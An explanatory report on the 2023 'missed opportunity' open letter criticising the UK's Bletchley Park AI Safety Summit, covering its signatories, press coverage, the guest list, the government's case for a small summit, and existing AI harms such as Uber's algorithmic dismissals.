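# The "missed opportunity" open letter on the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

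## What did the letter say, who signed it and how was it reported?

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 trade unions, rights organisations, technology bodies and individual experts sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of the United Kingdom. They called his government's upcoming AI Safety Summit "a missed opportunity". They argued that the people most affected by AI had little part in the summit while large companies were helping to shape the rules, and that the agenda prioritised remote dangers over the harm AI was already doing.

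The first global summit on AI safety took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Milton Keynes. Ministers, AI companies and academics attended, along with some civil society organisations (unions, charities, campaigns and other bodies outside government and business). The UK Government limited attendance to around 100 people and made "frontier AI" the main subject, according to its official introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). By this it meant general-purpose models that could perform many kinds of task and that matched or exceeded the most advanced models of the day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT.

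Officials wanted the summit to concentrate on misuse of such models, for example by somebody planning a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control, where an advanced system stops acting on human values and intentions. They argued that other forums, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, already dealt with other problems AI could cause, such as misinformation, discrimination and the mass automation of jobs. At home, the government was considering those problems through its white paper on AI regulation.

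Sunak made the political case at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on 26 October. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, could help terrorists and fraudsters, and in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" could escape human control. He did not present that last danger as imminent, and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many of the developers were themselves warning of them. He also said governments lacked a shared understanding of the risks, and hoped the summit would agree the first international statement about them.

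"The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," Sunak said, partly because his government had a presumption in favour of innovation and partly because he did not see how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he wanted the state to be able to test models itself. The government had put £100 million into a taskforce, and a new AI Safety Institute would examine models for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Only the developers were then testing their models, and Sunak, like his critics, did not want the country to rely on them "marking their own homework". He proposed building expertise within government with the companies' cooperation, while the signatories wanted a wider range of people involved.

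### The text

Three organisations coordinated the letter. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) is the federation of British trade unions, with 48 unions and 5.5 million members. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI that affect them. Open Rights Group campaigns in the UK for digital rights such as privacy and free expression. Adam Cantwell-Corn, who worked on the letter at Connected by Data, later described it as the work of a wider group, the Data and AI CSO (civil society organisation) Network. In *Adam's leaving blog*, Cantwell-Corn (2026) writes that groups that sometimes compete used the network to exchange information and support, and that its founders avoided making it a formal coalition because that would have ruled out too many participants.

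The letter, which the TUC reprinted in full with its press release, runs to about 300 words. It opens by quoting back to Sunak the government's own statement that the current upheaval in technology would "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another", then points out who was missing. The phrase "missed opportunity" also echoes the official introduction, which warned that turning away from AI safety would be a "monumental missed opportunity for mankind", though this may be accidental. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, had already used the phrase about the summit on 25 October, in *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023).

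The signatories wrote that the communities and workers most affected by AI "have been marginalised" and that the involvement of civil society organisations had been "selective and limited". This wording allows for some involvement, and at least one organisation that the coordinators named as a signatory, the research group AI Now Institute, was on the UK Government's guest list. The signatories had no published list to check their claim against, because the government released it on 31 October, a day after the letter.

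They also called the summit "a closed door event". Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had attributed the limit of 100 guests to the small venue. The official introduction gives a different reason, the need for "a small and focused discussion". To involve people outside the summit, the government streamed the keynote speeches, ran question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn, and partnered on four preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the industry body techUK. None of that gave outsiders a place in the discussions at Bletchley, which is presumably what the signatories meant.

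The signatories complained that the agenda was "overly focused on speculation" about the remote "existential risks" of frontier systems. An existential risk, in this debate, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. The official agenda was broader than that, since it included AI-assisted cyber attacks, which can do great damage without threatening humanity's survival. The word "overly" leaves room for some attention to existential risks, and at least one signatory read the letter this way. The Open Data Institute's *A week in data and AI* summed up the letter as a call to recognise risks to ordinary people today "rather than focusing solely on 'frontier AI'".

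In the same sentence, the signatories wrote that the corporations building these systems "now seek to shape the rules", which is a charge of conflict of interest. Because this comes right after the remark about speculation, readers may also infer that talk of distant catastrophe suits the companies. The signatories did not write that, and they did not describe how any company had influenced the programme.

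For many millions of people, they went on, the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now". Their examples:

- dismissal from a job by algorithm;
- unfair profiling for a loan, by identity or postcode;
- "authoritarian biometric surveillance", meaning systems that recognise people by their faces or other bodily traits;
- "discredited predictive policing", the use of software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it;
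- small businesses and artists "squeezed out", and innovation smothered, as a handful of large technology companies gain power.

The last of these is a complaint about markets, while the others concern what a system does to a particular person. The signatories had little space for evidence in 300 words and cited no cases, figures or sources, so the list depends on evidence from elsewhere. The workplace harm they chose was a machine firing a worker, and they did not mention mass unemployment or machines replacing workers.

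The signatories wrote that tackling these problems "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is the boldest claim in the letter and the least argued. It commits them to the view that future risks exist and need managing, so the letter cannot fairly be read as dismissing those risks. It also contradicts the official view that a summit could take up frontier risks and leave the rest to other forums. But the signatories did not explain how the work on present problems would help with later ones. One possible way is that a regulator that has learned to demand records from the maker of a hiring tool has the staff and legal powers to start on something more dangerous. Technical knowledge carries over less well, because an inspector learns very little from repairing a biased loan model about whether a chatbot could help somebody make a pathogen.

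The signatories asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for communities exposed to AI harms and for a wide range of expertise. The demand covered the summit "and the work that has to follow", but the summit was due to open in two days, so only the later work could realistically change. They did not define "equal", which could mean as many places as the companies had or a share in the decisions.

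The signatories proposed no law, named no company and did not ask Sunak to cancel the summit. Some of them wanted much more than the letter requested. In Usdaw's *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023), Paddy Lillis, general secretary of the shopworkers' union, called for "a proper legal framework" to protect workers' rights, and pointed to the pandemic furlough scheme as proof that ministers, employers and unions could design policy together. Damini Satija of Amnesty International wanted commitments that would bring governments "closer towards regulation", according to the organisation's *UK: Sunak's AI Summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of the technology*. A retail union, a civil liberties group and a software foundation could all sign a request for participation, but some of them would probably not have signed a request for a particular statute.

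The press release was blunter than the letter. In it, Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that the government had "denied proper representation" to unions and wider civil society, and that the future of AI should not be left to "tech bros and politicians". Cantwell-Corn attacked the "unacceptable domination of AI policy by narrow interests". Abby Burke, a policy manager at Open Rights Group, said the government had "bungled" a chance at global leadership. Burke also criticised the focus on "future, apocalyptic risks" when British public bodies were already using automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias, an argument the letter does not make.

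### The signatories

Unions made up a large part of the list. International and national federations signed, including the International Trade Union Confederation, the European Trade Union Confederation and the American AFL-CIO. So did British unions such as Unite, Unison, Prospect, Usdaw and the National Union of Journalists. The rights groups included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Access Now and ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression. The technology organisations included the AI Now Institute, the Open Data Institute and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

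Academics and members of the House of Lords signed as individuals. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* highlighted two signatories who had advised the government on AI. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government disbanded in September 2023. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, an independent committee that advised ministers on AI strategy.

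The number of organisations that signed is less clear than headlines suggested, partly because the coordinators' press release was inconsistent. It counts "more than 100 UK and international organisations, experts and campaigners" at the top and "more than 100 civil society organisations" a few lines later. The total included individuals, so "over 100 signatories", the wording in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, is more accurate than the second description. Press descriptions also varied. HR Grapevine's *Unions criticise Government for leaving workers out of AI summit* (2023) refers to "individuals and groups", including tech executives, while Verdict described all the signatories as "over 100 union groups and officials". The total also changed. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The UK AI Summit* that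 the letter had been lost in his email and that he had now signed it. By then, governments had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement on AI risks.

The reported membership figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The TUC's release said the federations represented "tens of millions of workers worldwide". Computer Weekly raised this to hundreds of millions, with 12.5 million for the AFL-CIO, 45 million for the European confederation and 191 million for the international one. But the AFL-CIO belongs to the international confederation, and the TUC belongs to both the international and the European one. A British shop assistant in Usdaw is therefore counted in Usdaw's 350,000, the TUC's 5.5 million, the European confederation's 45 million and the international confederation's 191 million. The list of signatories also overlaps, because UNI Global Union,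 a federation of service-sector unions, signed alongside its own European region. A federation's signature records a decision by its leadership and doesn't show how many members had a view on Bletchley Park.

British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* wrongly named the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, as signatories, which made the letter appear to have more institutional backing than it did. Neither signed as a body. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* gives the coordinators' wording as "individuals associated to the AI Council, Alan Turing Institute & British Computing Society". The Turing Institute was one of the government's partners for the preparatory events and was on the summit's guest list.

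### The coverage

*AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), the campaign's log of its publicity, lists 49 items from 30 October to 6 November. The Financial Times broke the story as an exclusive and also printed a letter to the editor that referred to it. The Guardian's three entries are all opinion columns. A Sky News headline combined the warning about "here and now" threats with the arrival of Elon Musk and the head of OpenAI. Connected by Data's spokespeople appeared on the BBC's six and ten o'clock television news, on LBC and on Vanessa Feltz's talk show. Most of the remaining items are from the trade press, political newsletters and foreign outlets.

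The log lists 49 items, but only about 40 remain after merging repeats and removing items that don't belong. The Associated Press (AP) has its own entry, and its story appears again under ABC News, the Houston Chronicle and an industrial equipment magazine. Three more entries, from India, Africa and Turkey, share a headline with The Guardian Nigeria's *UK kicks off world's first AI safety summit* (2023), which is an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story, and AFP also has its own entry. CNBC's guide to who was attending is counted twice. FE News' *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* reprints the press release. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* describes a similar statement that 11 organisations inside the summit released on 1 November, not this letter. One of the Guardian columns dates from 16 November, outside the period the log covers.

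The log also undercounts some coverage. It omits the Malay Mail and VOA, both of which quoted the letter, and counts a radio interview that went to eight regional BBC stations as one item. It puts visitors to the letter's website at 4,600 "as at 6 November 2024", but the year may be a mistake for 2023.

Many of these mentions were brief. AFP's report in the Malay Mail is a general preview of the summit, covering the guests, Sunak's aims, rival plans from the G7 and the White House, and China's invitation. It mentions the letter in its last two paragraphs. In the version The Star published as *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity*, AP gave the letter one sentence, along with the government's reply that it would have the right mix of attendees. Both agencies accurately described the signatories as a mix of groups and experts.

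The longer reports contained mistakes, nearly all of which made the letter sound harsher than it was. Computer Weekly, which published the fullest account, attributed the phrase "future, apocalyptic risks" to the letter, although it was Burke's, from the press release. Other reports similarly attributed other parts of the press release to the letter.

| Report | What it attributed to the letter | Where that came from | What the signatories wrote |
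|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Weekly | A focus on "future, apocalyptic risks" | Burke's press statement | "speculation" about remote "existential risks" |
| Computer Weekly | "No representation" of affected workers or communities | The reporter's paraphrase | "marginalised" |
| PoliticsHome | Unacceptable domination by "narrow interests" | Cantwell-Corn's press statement | Corporations "seek to shape the rules" |
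| British Safety Council | A "select few corporations" invited to shape the rules | The press release, which has no "invited" | Corporations "seek to shape the rules" |
| Verdict | Concern for workers at risk of displacement by AI | The reporter's paraphrase | Workers "most affected by AI" |

The PoliticsHome entry comes from *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*, a long survey of doubts about the event. Morning Star's *AI summit is dominated by Big Tech and a 'missed opportunity'* likewise reported the groups as saying they had been "excluded", a word that Burke used but the letter does not. The coordinators had themselves supplied this tone in the same email or web page as the letter. The difference in wording matters because a single union on the guest list would refute a claim of total exclusion, but not the letter's phrase "selective and limited".

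Cantwell-Corn wrote in 2026 that the coverage "helped to pull AI's societal harms into the frame". He was a coordinator of the campaign, and the log can show only that the letter circulated. Others had been making the same complaint for days. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* included reactions to Sunak's speech from experts who thought he dwelt too much on speculative catastrophe. AP gave less space to the letter than to Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on AI policy, who had called the summit's focus "a bit too narrow" at a panel the week before. The letter added many names to that criticism, including those of the unions.

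## Who was invited to Bletchley Park, and who was left out?

The signatories wrote without seeing the guest list, which officials had added to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) by 31 October. Earlier that month The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, had asked for the list several times. About two weeks before the summit, the ministry responsible for it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), replied that it did not "confirm attendees this far in advance", according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit*.

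Critics therefore had to rely on press reports, officials' remarks and whether they had been invited themselves. Some expected worse than what happened. Byline Times, for instance, thought civil society would have no part in the second day, but at least one civil society guest spoke that day.

The TUC had firmer grounds for its complaint. Baroness O'Grady, its former general secretary, had asked in the House of Lords whether ministers planned to invite the TUC. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, replied on 26 October in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023). He wrote that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights" and thanked union representatives for their engagement so far, but did not answer the question about an invitation.

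### The official list

The UK Government listed 120 bodies besides itself: 27 governments, 7 multilateral organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO, 40 companies and related organisations, and 46 bodies under "academia and civil society". Industry made up a third of the list, and academia and civil society slightly more, so it's hard to say from these figures that companies dominated.

But the last heading included both the University of Oxford and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It is more useful to sort the 46 organisations by their main work on AI.

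| Kind of body | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, academies and research institutes | 27 | Including Oxford, Stanford, the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| AI safety organisations | 7 | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
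| Think tanks and policy bodies | 5 | Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, Collective Intelligence Project, Partnership on AI, RAND Corporation |
| Rights and accountability groups | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, African Commission on Human and People's Rights, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation, Real ML |

Anything inside a university counts as academic here, even if it studies policy. ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), the government's research funder, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that was also on the industry list, are counted as academic too, though they fit less clearly. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker, but it funds a lot of AI safety work. The rights row is generous because it includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, which could be classed as a think tank, and the African Commission,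 which is an intergovernmental body. Without those two, the row has five groups out of 120.

No trade union was on the list. Businesses had techUK, a trade association, and the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI developers set up, but workers had no equivalent. Consumers International and the children's rights group 5Rights had signed the letter but were not on the list. Two other signatories, AI Now and Mozilla, were on it, so the letter's supporters had some involvement, though it was limited, as they had complained.

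Half of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States, according to *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, by the technology news site UKTN. UKTN classed 34 of the guests as technology companies, of which 18 were large established firms and 16 were start-ups or growing younger companies. A few of the other six were not conventional businesses, including EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the Omidyar Group, a philanthropic organisation.

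A count of organisations doesn't show how many people each one sent, how long they spoke or whether anybody took notice. It also counts Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind as two. In January 2024, the UK Government told an MP that the list covered only organisations that had confirmed beforehand, and promised a more detailed list "in due course". Another MP had asked for the list of invitations as well as attendees, but the UK Government referred them to the published list of organisations, so there is no way to tell who declined.

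Resources differ too. Progress' *Sunak's AI Safety Summit* put the combined market value of five of the corporate guests at $6.55 trillion and compared it with the Alan Turing Institute's annual income of £51 million. Comparing market value with annual income exaggerates the gap, but the Turing is one of the better-funded bodies on its side of the list, and most campaign groups have far less.

### The second day

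The guest list covers the whole event, but the second day was much smaller. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs on 8 November that it had two tracks (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a meeting for ministers from all 28 countries, including China. Its main result was an agreement to produce a report on the state of the science. Sunak chaired the other track, which was for "like-minded countries only", and invited nine AI developers to it.

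The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement from Sunak's track, lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the UK and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It mentions no civil society organisation and lists no African or Latin American government, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Brazil were on the main guest list.

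This meeting produced the agreement on testing new models before release, which Donelan later called "truly a game changer". Clifford's reason for keeping it small was security. He said the testing would be intrusive and needed countries with aligned values and a record of security cooperation, working with companies in their own jurisdictions. That is a fair reason for leaving out China, and the companies had to be there because the models were theirs, but security is a weaker reason for including so few independent people to question the terms.

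Some civil society representatives did attend. The UK government had promised "governments, companies and experts" in its *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme*, and Amba Kak, executive director of AI Now, attended on both days. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told the leaders and executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room".

Most of her speech was about market power. She argued that a few companies had gathered the data, computing power, talent and capital that AI needs, and that the industry's push towards ever larger models increased everybody's dependence on them. Her examples were Nvidia's near-monopoly in chips and the hold of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on cloud computing. She said this concentration harmed innovation and national security and created single points of failure in the financial system, but thought the damage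 to democracy might matter most. She wanted people without a commercial stake to drive the discussion, and hoped that the next summits, in South Korea and France, would be "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power".

Kak welcomed the momentum behind independent testing but said the companies' voluntary agreement would remain fragile until lawmakers wrote it into national rules. She asked whether the evaluators would have the money, access and legal protection to be independent, and argued that any harms they found must have enforceable consequences. Six days later, Clifford conceded part of this to the MPs, saying that the companies had entered the agreement in good faith but could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

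### The attendees' communique

Kak's organisation had already joined other guests in a public statement on the first day. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) carries the names of seven organisations and five individuals, although Scientific American counted 11 organisations. The seven were the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Real ML and Responsible AI UK. The individuals were:

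- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study;
- Camille Francois of Columbia University;
- Chinasa T. Okolo of the Brookings Institution;
- Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mozilla;
- Marietje Schaake of Stanford.

They went further than the letter, which had proposed no legislation. They wanted governments to enforce the laws that already applied to AI and then add new ones. The new laws would require independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, provide for redress and legal liability when things went wrong, and let regulators impose sanctions. They rejected voluntary measures and self-regulation, and pointed to medicines, cars and aircraft as industries where safety rules had helped innovation.

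They also explained how work on present problems would help with later ones, an explanation missing from the letter. They argued that a society that lacks the "institutions, laws, powers, and accountability" for today's problems will not have them when new problems arrive.

The guests set three priorities for international work, including the work of any new safety institutes. First, researchers should study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and should be willing to ask whether a task needs AI at all. Second, research meant to guide policy must be independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of access to data, so that companies do not "assign and mark their own homework". Third, governments should not delay protections such as mandatory transparency and testing on the grounds that more research is needed, because the evidence of harm already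 justified them.

Civil society guests at the summit wrote that the organisers had invited only a small part of the civil society groups working on AI. They said their views were therefore "the perspectives of a limited few" and could not stand in for those of the communities that AI affected. They asked for more voices, particularly from outside the richer countries, and warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts would concentrate power further. Because the guests had little to gain by saying that too few others were invited, their statement is better evidence for judging the letter than a complaint from those left out.

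Five of the seven rights groups in the table signed as organisations, so in one sense the statement came from the people most likely to write it. The exception among the signatories is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, including those from AI. Its signature shows that an organisation could worry about catastrophe and still want rules for present harms and a wider guest list. None of the other six safety organisations signed, and it is unclear whether anybody asked them to.

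### The government's case for a small summit

Sunak does not appear to have replied to the letter in public. The only government response in the press coverage or the parliamentary record is one line carried by the Associated Press. Any fuller answer has to come from what ministers and officials said to other people.

Clifford had made the main argument weeks before in a thread on X, which Tech Monitor quoted. He wrote that about 100 people would attend, divided roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and "representatives of international civil society". Because the venue was small and he wanted a tightly focused meeting, there would be "very tough decisions about invitations", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*. Only companies "building the most powerful models" would come. He denied that this would help them "pull up the drawbridge",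 saying the aim was to put more scrutiny on the firms with potentially dangerous systems and leave the rest free to innovate. In UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), Camrose called the size limit a "downside of Bletchley Park", though he said it had forced some discipline on the department.

Lack of space can't be the whole reason no union was invited, since the list included 40 industry bodies. A small meeting does have advantages when governments as far apart as the United States and China are trying to agree a text, but the British government chose the venue, and it did not apply Clifford's rule about companies very strictly. Palantir sells data analysis software, Helsing is a defence start-up, and Darktrace and Trail of Bits work in cybersecurity. Some of these firms may have had useful expertise, but none was building the most powerful models, and Clifford needed only nine developers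 for the second day.

*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary from the University of Southampton, argued that a growing series of summits could combine open discussion among many groups with closed negotiations between states, as the UN climate conferences do. It also defended the companies' presence, arguing that no set of rules is likely to work without them.

The government also answered that people could contribute without attending. It counted 24 events before the summit, which had hundreds of participants overall, and ministers attended most of them. Its partners included the British Standards Institution and the Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs, as well as the two academies, the Turing Institute and techUK. There were separate roundtables for business leaders, venture capital firms and think tanks. Officials described the participants as coming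 from the "media, business, charity, and research sectors". They did not mention unions, so the engagement for which Camrose thanked union representatives may have happened elsewhere.

Participants at these events did raise many of the critics' worries, including bias, deepfakes, job losses, monopoly power and "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. But the official summary does not show who held each view or how many people shared it. It also identifies no change to the programme that resulted from the events, and officials published it on 31 October, which left readers little time to act on it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute offered better evidence of influence when he told PoliticsHome that feedback over the summer had led the government to widen the summit's scope to risks such as misinformation.

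MPs came closest to raising the letter's charge directly on 8 November, when Dawn Butler, a Labour member, said at the committee hearing that some organisations had felt left out. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official giving evidence with Clifford, replied that the reporting had been "slightly overdone". He thought the split between civil society groups worried about present risks and technical bodies or companies worried about existential ones was "massively oversold", and said the guests did not fit it. The guest list supports him on that point, as it includes as many rights groups as safety organisations. Butler did not ask specifically about unions, and Mian did not explain their absence.

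Clifford's later career has made his role in choosing the guests look more awkward. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that he had taken a "global lobbying role" with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Both organisations were on the 2023 guest list, and Clifford already chaired ARIA at the time. But an appointment three years later is not evidence that he favoured either of them when he helped to choose the guests.

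### Others who felt left out

Unions and rights groups were not the only ones left out. Labour's shadow technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was not invited, and his colleague Alex Davies-Jones told PoliticsHome that the government had not briefed the opposition at all (*Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*). When Donelan reported to the Commons on 9 November, Scottish National Party MPs complained that she had excluded the devolved governments, and Labour's Kevin Brennan asked why the creative industries had been excluded. She replied that the UK government had represented Scotland because AI was not a devolved matter (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). She told Brennan that "not everybody could be engaged and attend" a two-day summit about frontier AI, and that ministers had held roundtables with the creative industries beforehand. Her reply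 to Brennan is probably the closest any minister came to answering the letter's first charge, though it concerned a different group.

Start-ups had less reason than unions to complain of being left out. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the investment firm OpenOcean, complained in The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK's AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023) that the organisers had shut out much of the start-up community. In the same article, Victor Botev of Iris.ai, an Oslo start-up, said that smaller firms and open-source developers, who publish their models or code for others to use, were not being heard on regulation. But by UKTN's count, nearly half the technology companies on the list were start-ups or growing younger firms, though these tended to be the older and larger ones. The list also included Hugging Face, Mistral, Stability AI and EleutherAI, all prominent in open-source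 AI, although open-source developers could reasonably have asked for more places.

Academics were the largest group in their category of guests, so complaints that too few were invited are hard to justify. Hector Zenil, a former Turing Institute researcher who founded a healthcare start-up, wanted a better balance between commercial and academic guests and worried that companies invested in one kind of AI would dominate. Others objected on behalf of people outside universities. Juan Grigera, in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, repeated the letter's argument almost word for word, including the phrase "missed opportunity".

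The complaint that poorer countries were left out is stronger. Only four of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on the list are based outside high-income countries: two in China, the African Commission, and the National University of Cordoba in Argentina. Poorer countries were better represented among the governments, which included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, but none of these six took part in the testing agreement.

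Even the summit's defenders accepted this was a problem. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the event was a good idea and mostly well executed. He praised the range of expert views and the decision to invite China, but thought a discussion that risked looking "Anglo-American" would not satisfy countries such as Nigeria, Brazil and India for long. Clifford told MPs that the place of the global south had come up repeatedly at Bletchley, because so few companies, in so few countries, could afford to build the largest models.

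Okolo, who signed the communique, told Scientific American that the main conversations also left out the harm to data labellers, the workers who sort and tag the material that developers use to train AI. She considered them arguably the most essential workers in the industry.

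## Did the summit neglect the harms AI was already causing?

The signatories' complaint about the agenda combines three claims: AI was already doing serious harm, the summit neglected that harm, and focusing on remote risks draws attention away from present harm. They stated the first two and only implied the third. Someone could easily accept the first and reject the others.

### Harm before the summit

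The signatories could have cited a recent case of dismissal by algorithm. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber closed the accounts of four of the drivers for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. Three of them got no details of the alleged fraud.

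Uber argued that people had made the decisions. Its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team had to weigh other facts before confirming the result. The judges rejected this argument for three of the drivers. Uber could not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that it had asked the drivers for their side. They thought the human review was little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer. Their dismissals therefore broke the limits on fully automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. The case concerned how Uber made its decisions and what it had to disclose, so the ruling doesn't establish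 whether any of the drivers had committed fraud.

The judges also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets entitled it to withhold its reasons. Uber then gave two of the drivers, from the UK and Portugal, more information about the human review but none about the automated part. On 5 October, less than four weeks before the letter, a lower court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. That account comes from the drivers' union (ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*), but the EU's agency for working conditions gives the same figures (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

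The Netherlands also had a well-documented case of bias by a public body. In 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefits. Among other breaches, the regulator found that officials had discriminated by using a model that counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk when it selected claims for closer checks. The wider scandal, in which the state wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, also had other causes, including strict rules that could cost a family a whole year's benefit over a small error.

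In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully (*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*). Officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the judges did not find that it was.

These cases show that the harm was real, but not how common it was. They also pose a problem for the letter's argument, because Uber's fraud rules, a benefits risk model and a face-matching system are not frontier AI. A summit on frontier models would have missed all three even if it had not discussed extinction.

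But the UK government had chosen that limit itself, and it defined AI safety much more broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI, including economic harms and harms to individuals. That definition would cover a driver's dismissal by software.

### What was on the agenda

The UK Government published the summit programme on 16 October, two weeks before the letter, so the signatories could have read it. The programme listed eight roundtables for the first day. Four were about the risks from misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the "integration of frontier AI into society". The other four were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

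Only one of the eight sessions was mainly about losing control of AI, the danger that best fits the signatories' phrase "existential risks". The misuse session was partly about the present. Its chair reported that models such as GPT-4 already made it slightly easier for less skilled people to carry out attacks, according to *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summary of the day's discussions.

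Even the session on loss of control reached cautious conclusions. Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who chaired it, reported that existing models did "not present an existential risk". Her group was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially escape human control, but thought there was too little evidence to rule out a threat from future models.

Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who also signed the attendees' communique, chaired the roundtable on society. The programme listed elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality for discussion. She reported that frontier AI threatened democracy, human rights and fairness, and that governments should make better use of existing rules on matters such as privacy and liability. Her group also wanted tests that reflected how people really used the models, and a wide range of citizens on government advisory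 boards.

Bias barely appears in her summary. Officials dropped the word from the published description of the session, and it appears in her conclusions only as a problem that AI might help to solve. But Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that reports of its exclusion were wrong. The new AI Safety Institute had opened each roundtable with a presentation, and one on bias and social harms showed that a frontier model was already giving less ambitious advice when the user appeared to be working class.

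The chairs' summaries for the first day match the letter's examples only loosely:

| Harm named in the letter | Nearest point in the chairs' summaries |
|---|---|
| Dismissal by algorithm | None, apart from general remarks on skills and economic opportunity |
| Unfair profiling for loans | Threats to fairness and equality |
| Biometric surveillance | Threats to civil rights, and the use of existing privacy rules |
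| Predictive policing | Threats to civil rights |
| Small businesses and artists squeezed out | Intellectual property, and a warning about concentrated power |

Work was the largest gap. No chair on the first day reported any discussion of dismissal, hiring, job losses or trade unions, and the government reported none in its companion paper on the second day. Ministers discussed skills training that day, along with the benefits of AI and the danger of deepfakes in the following year's elections, a risk they said was already materialising.

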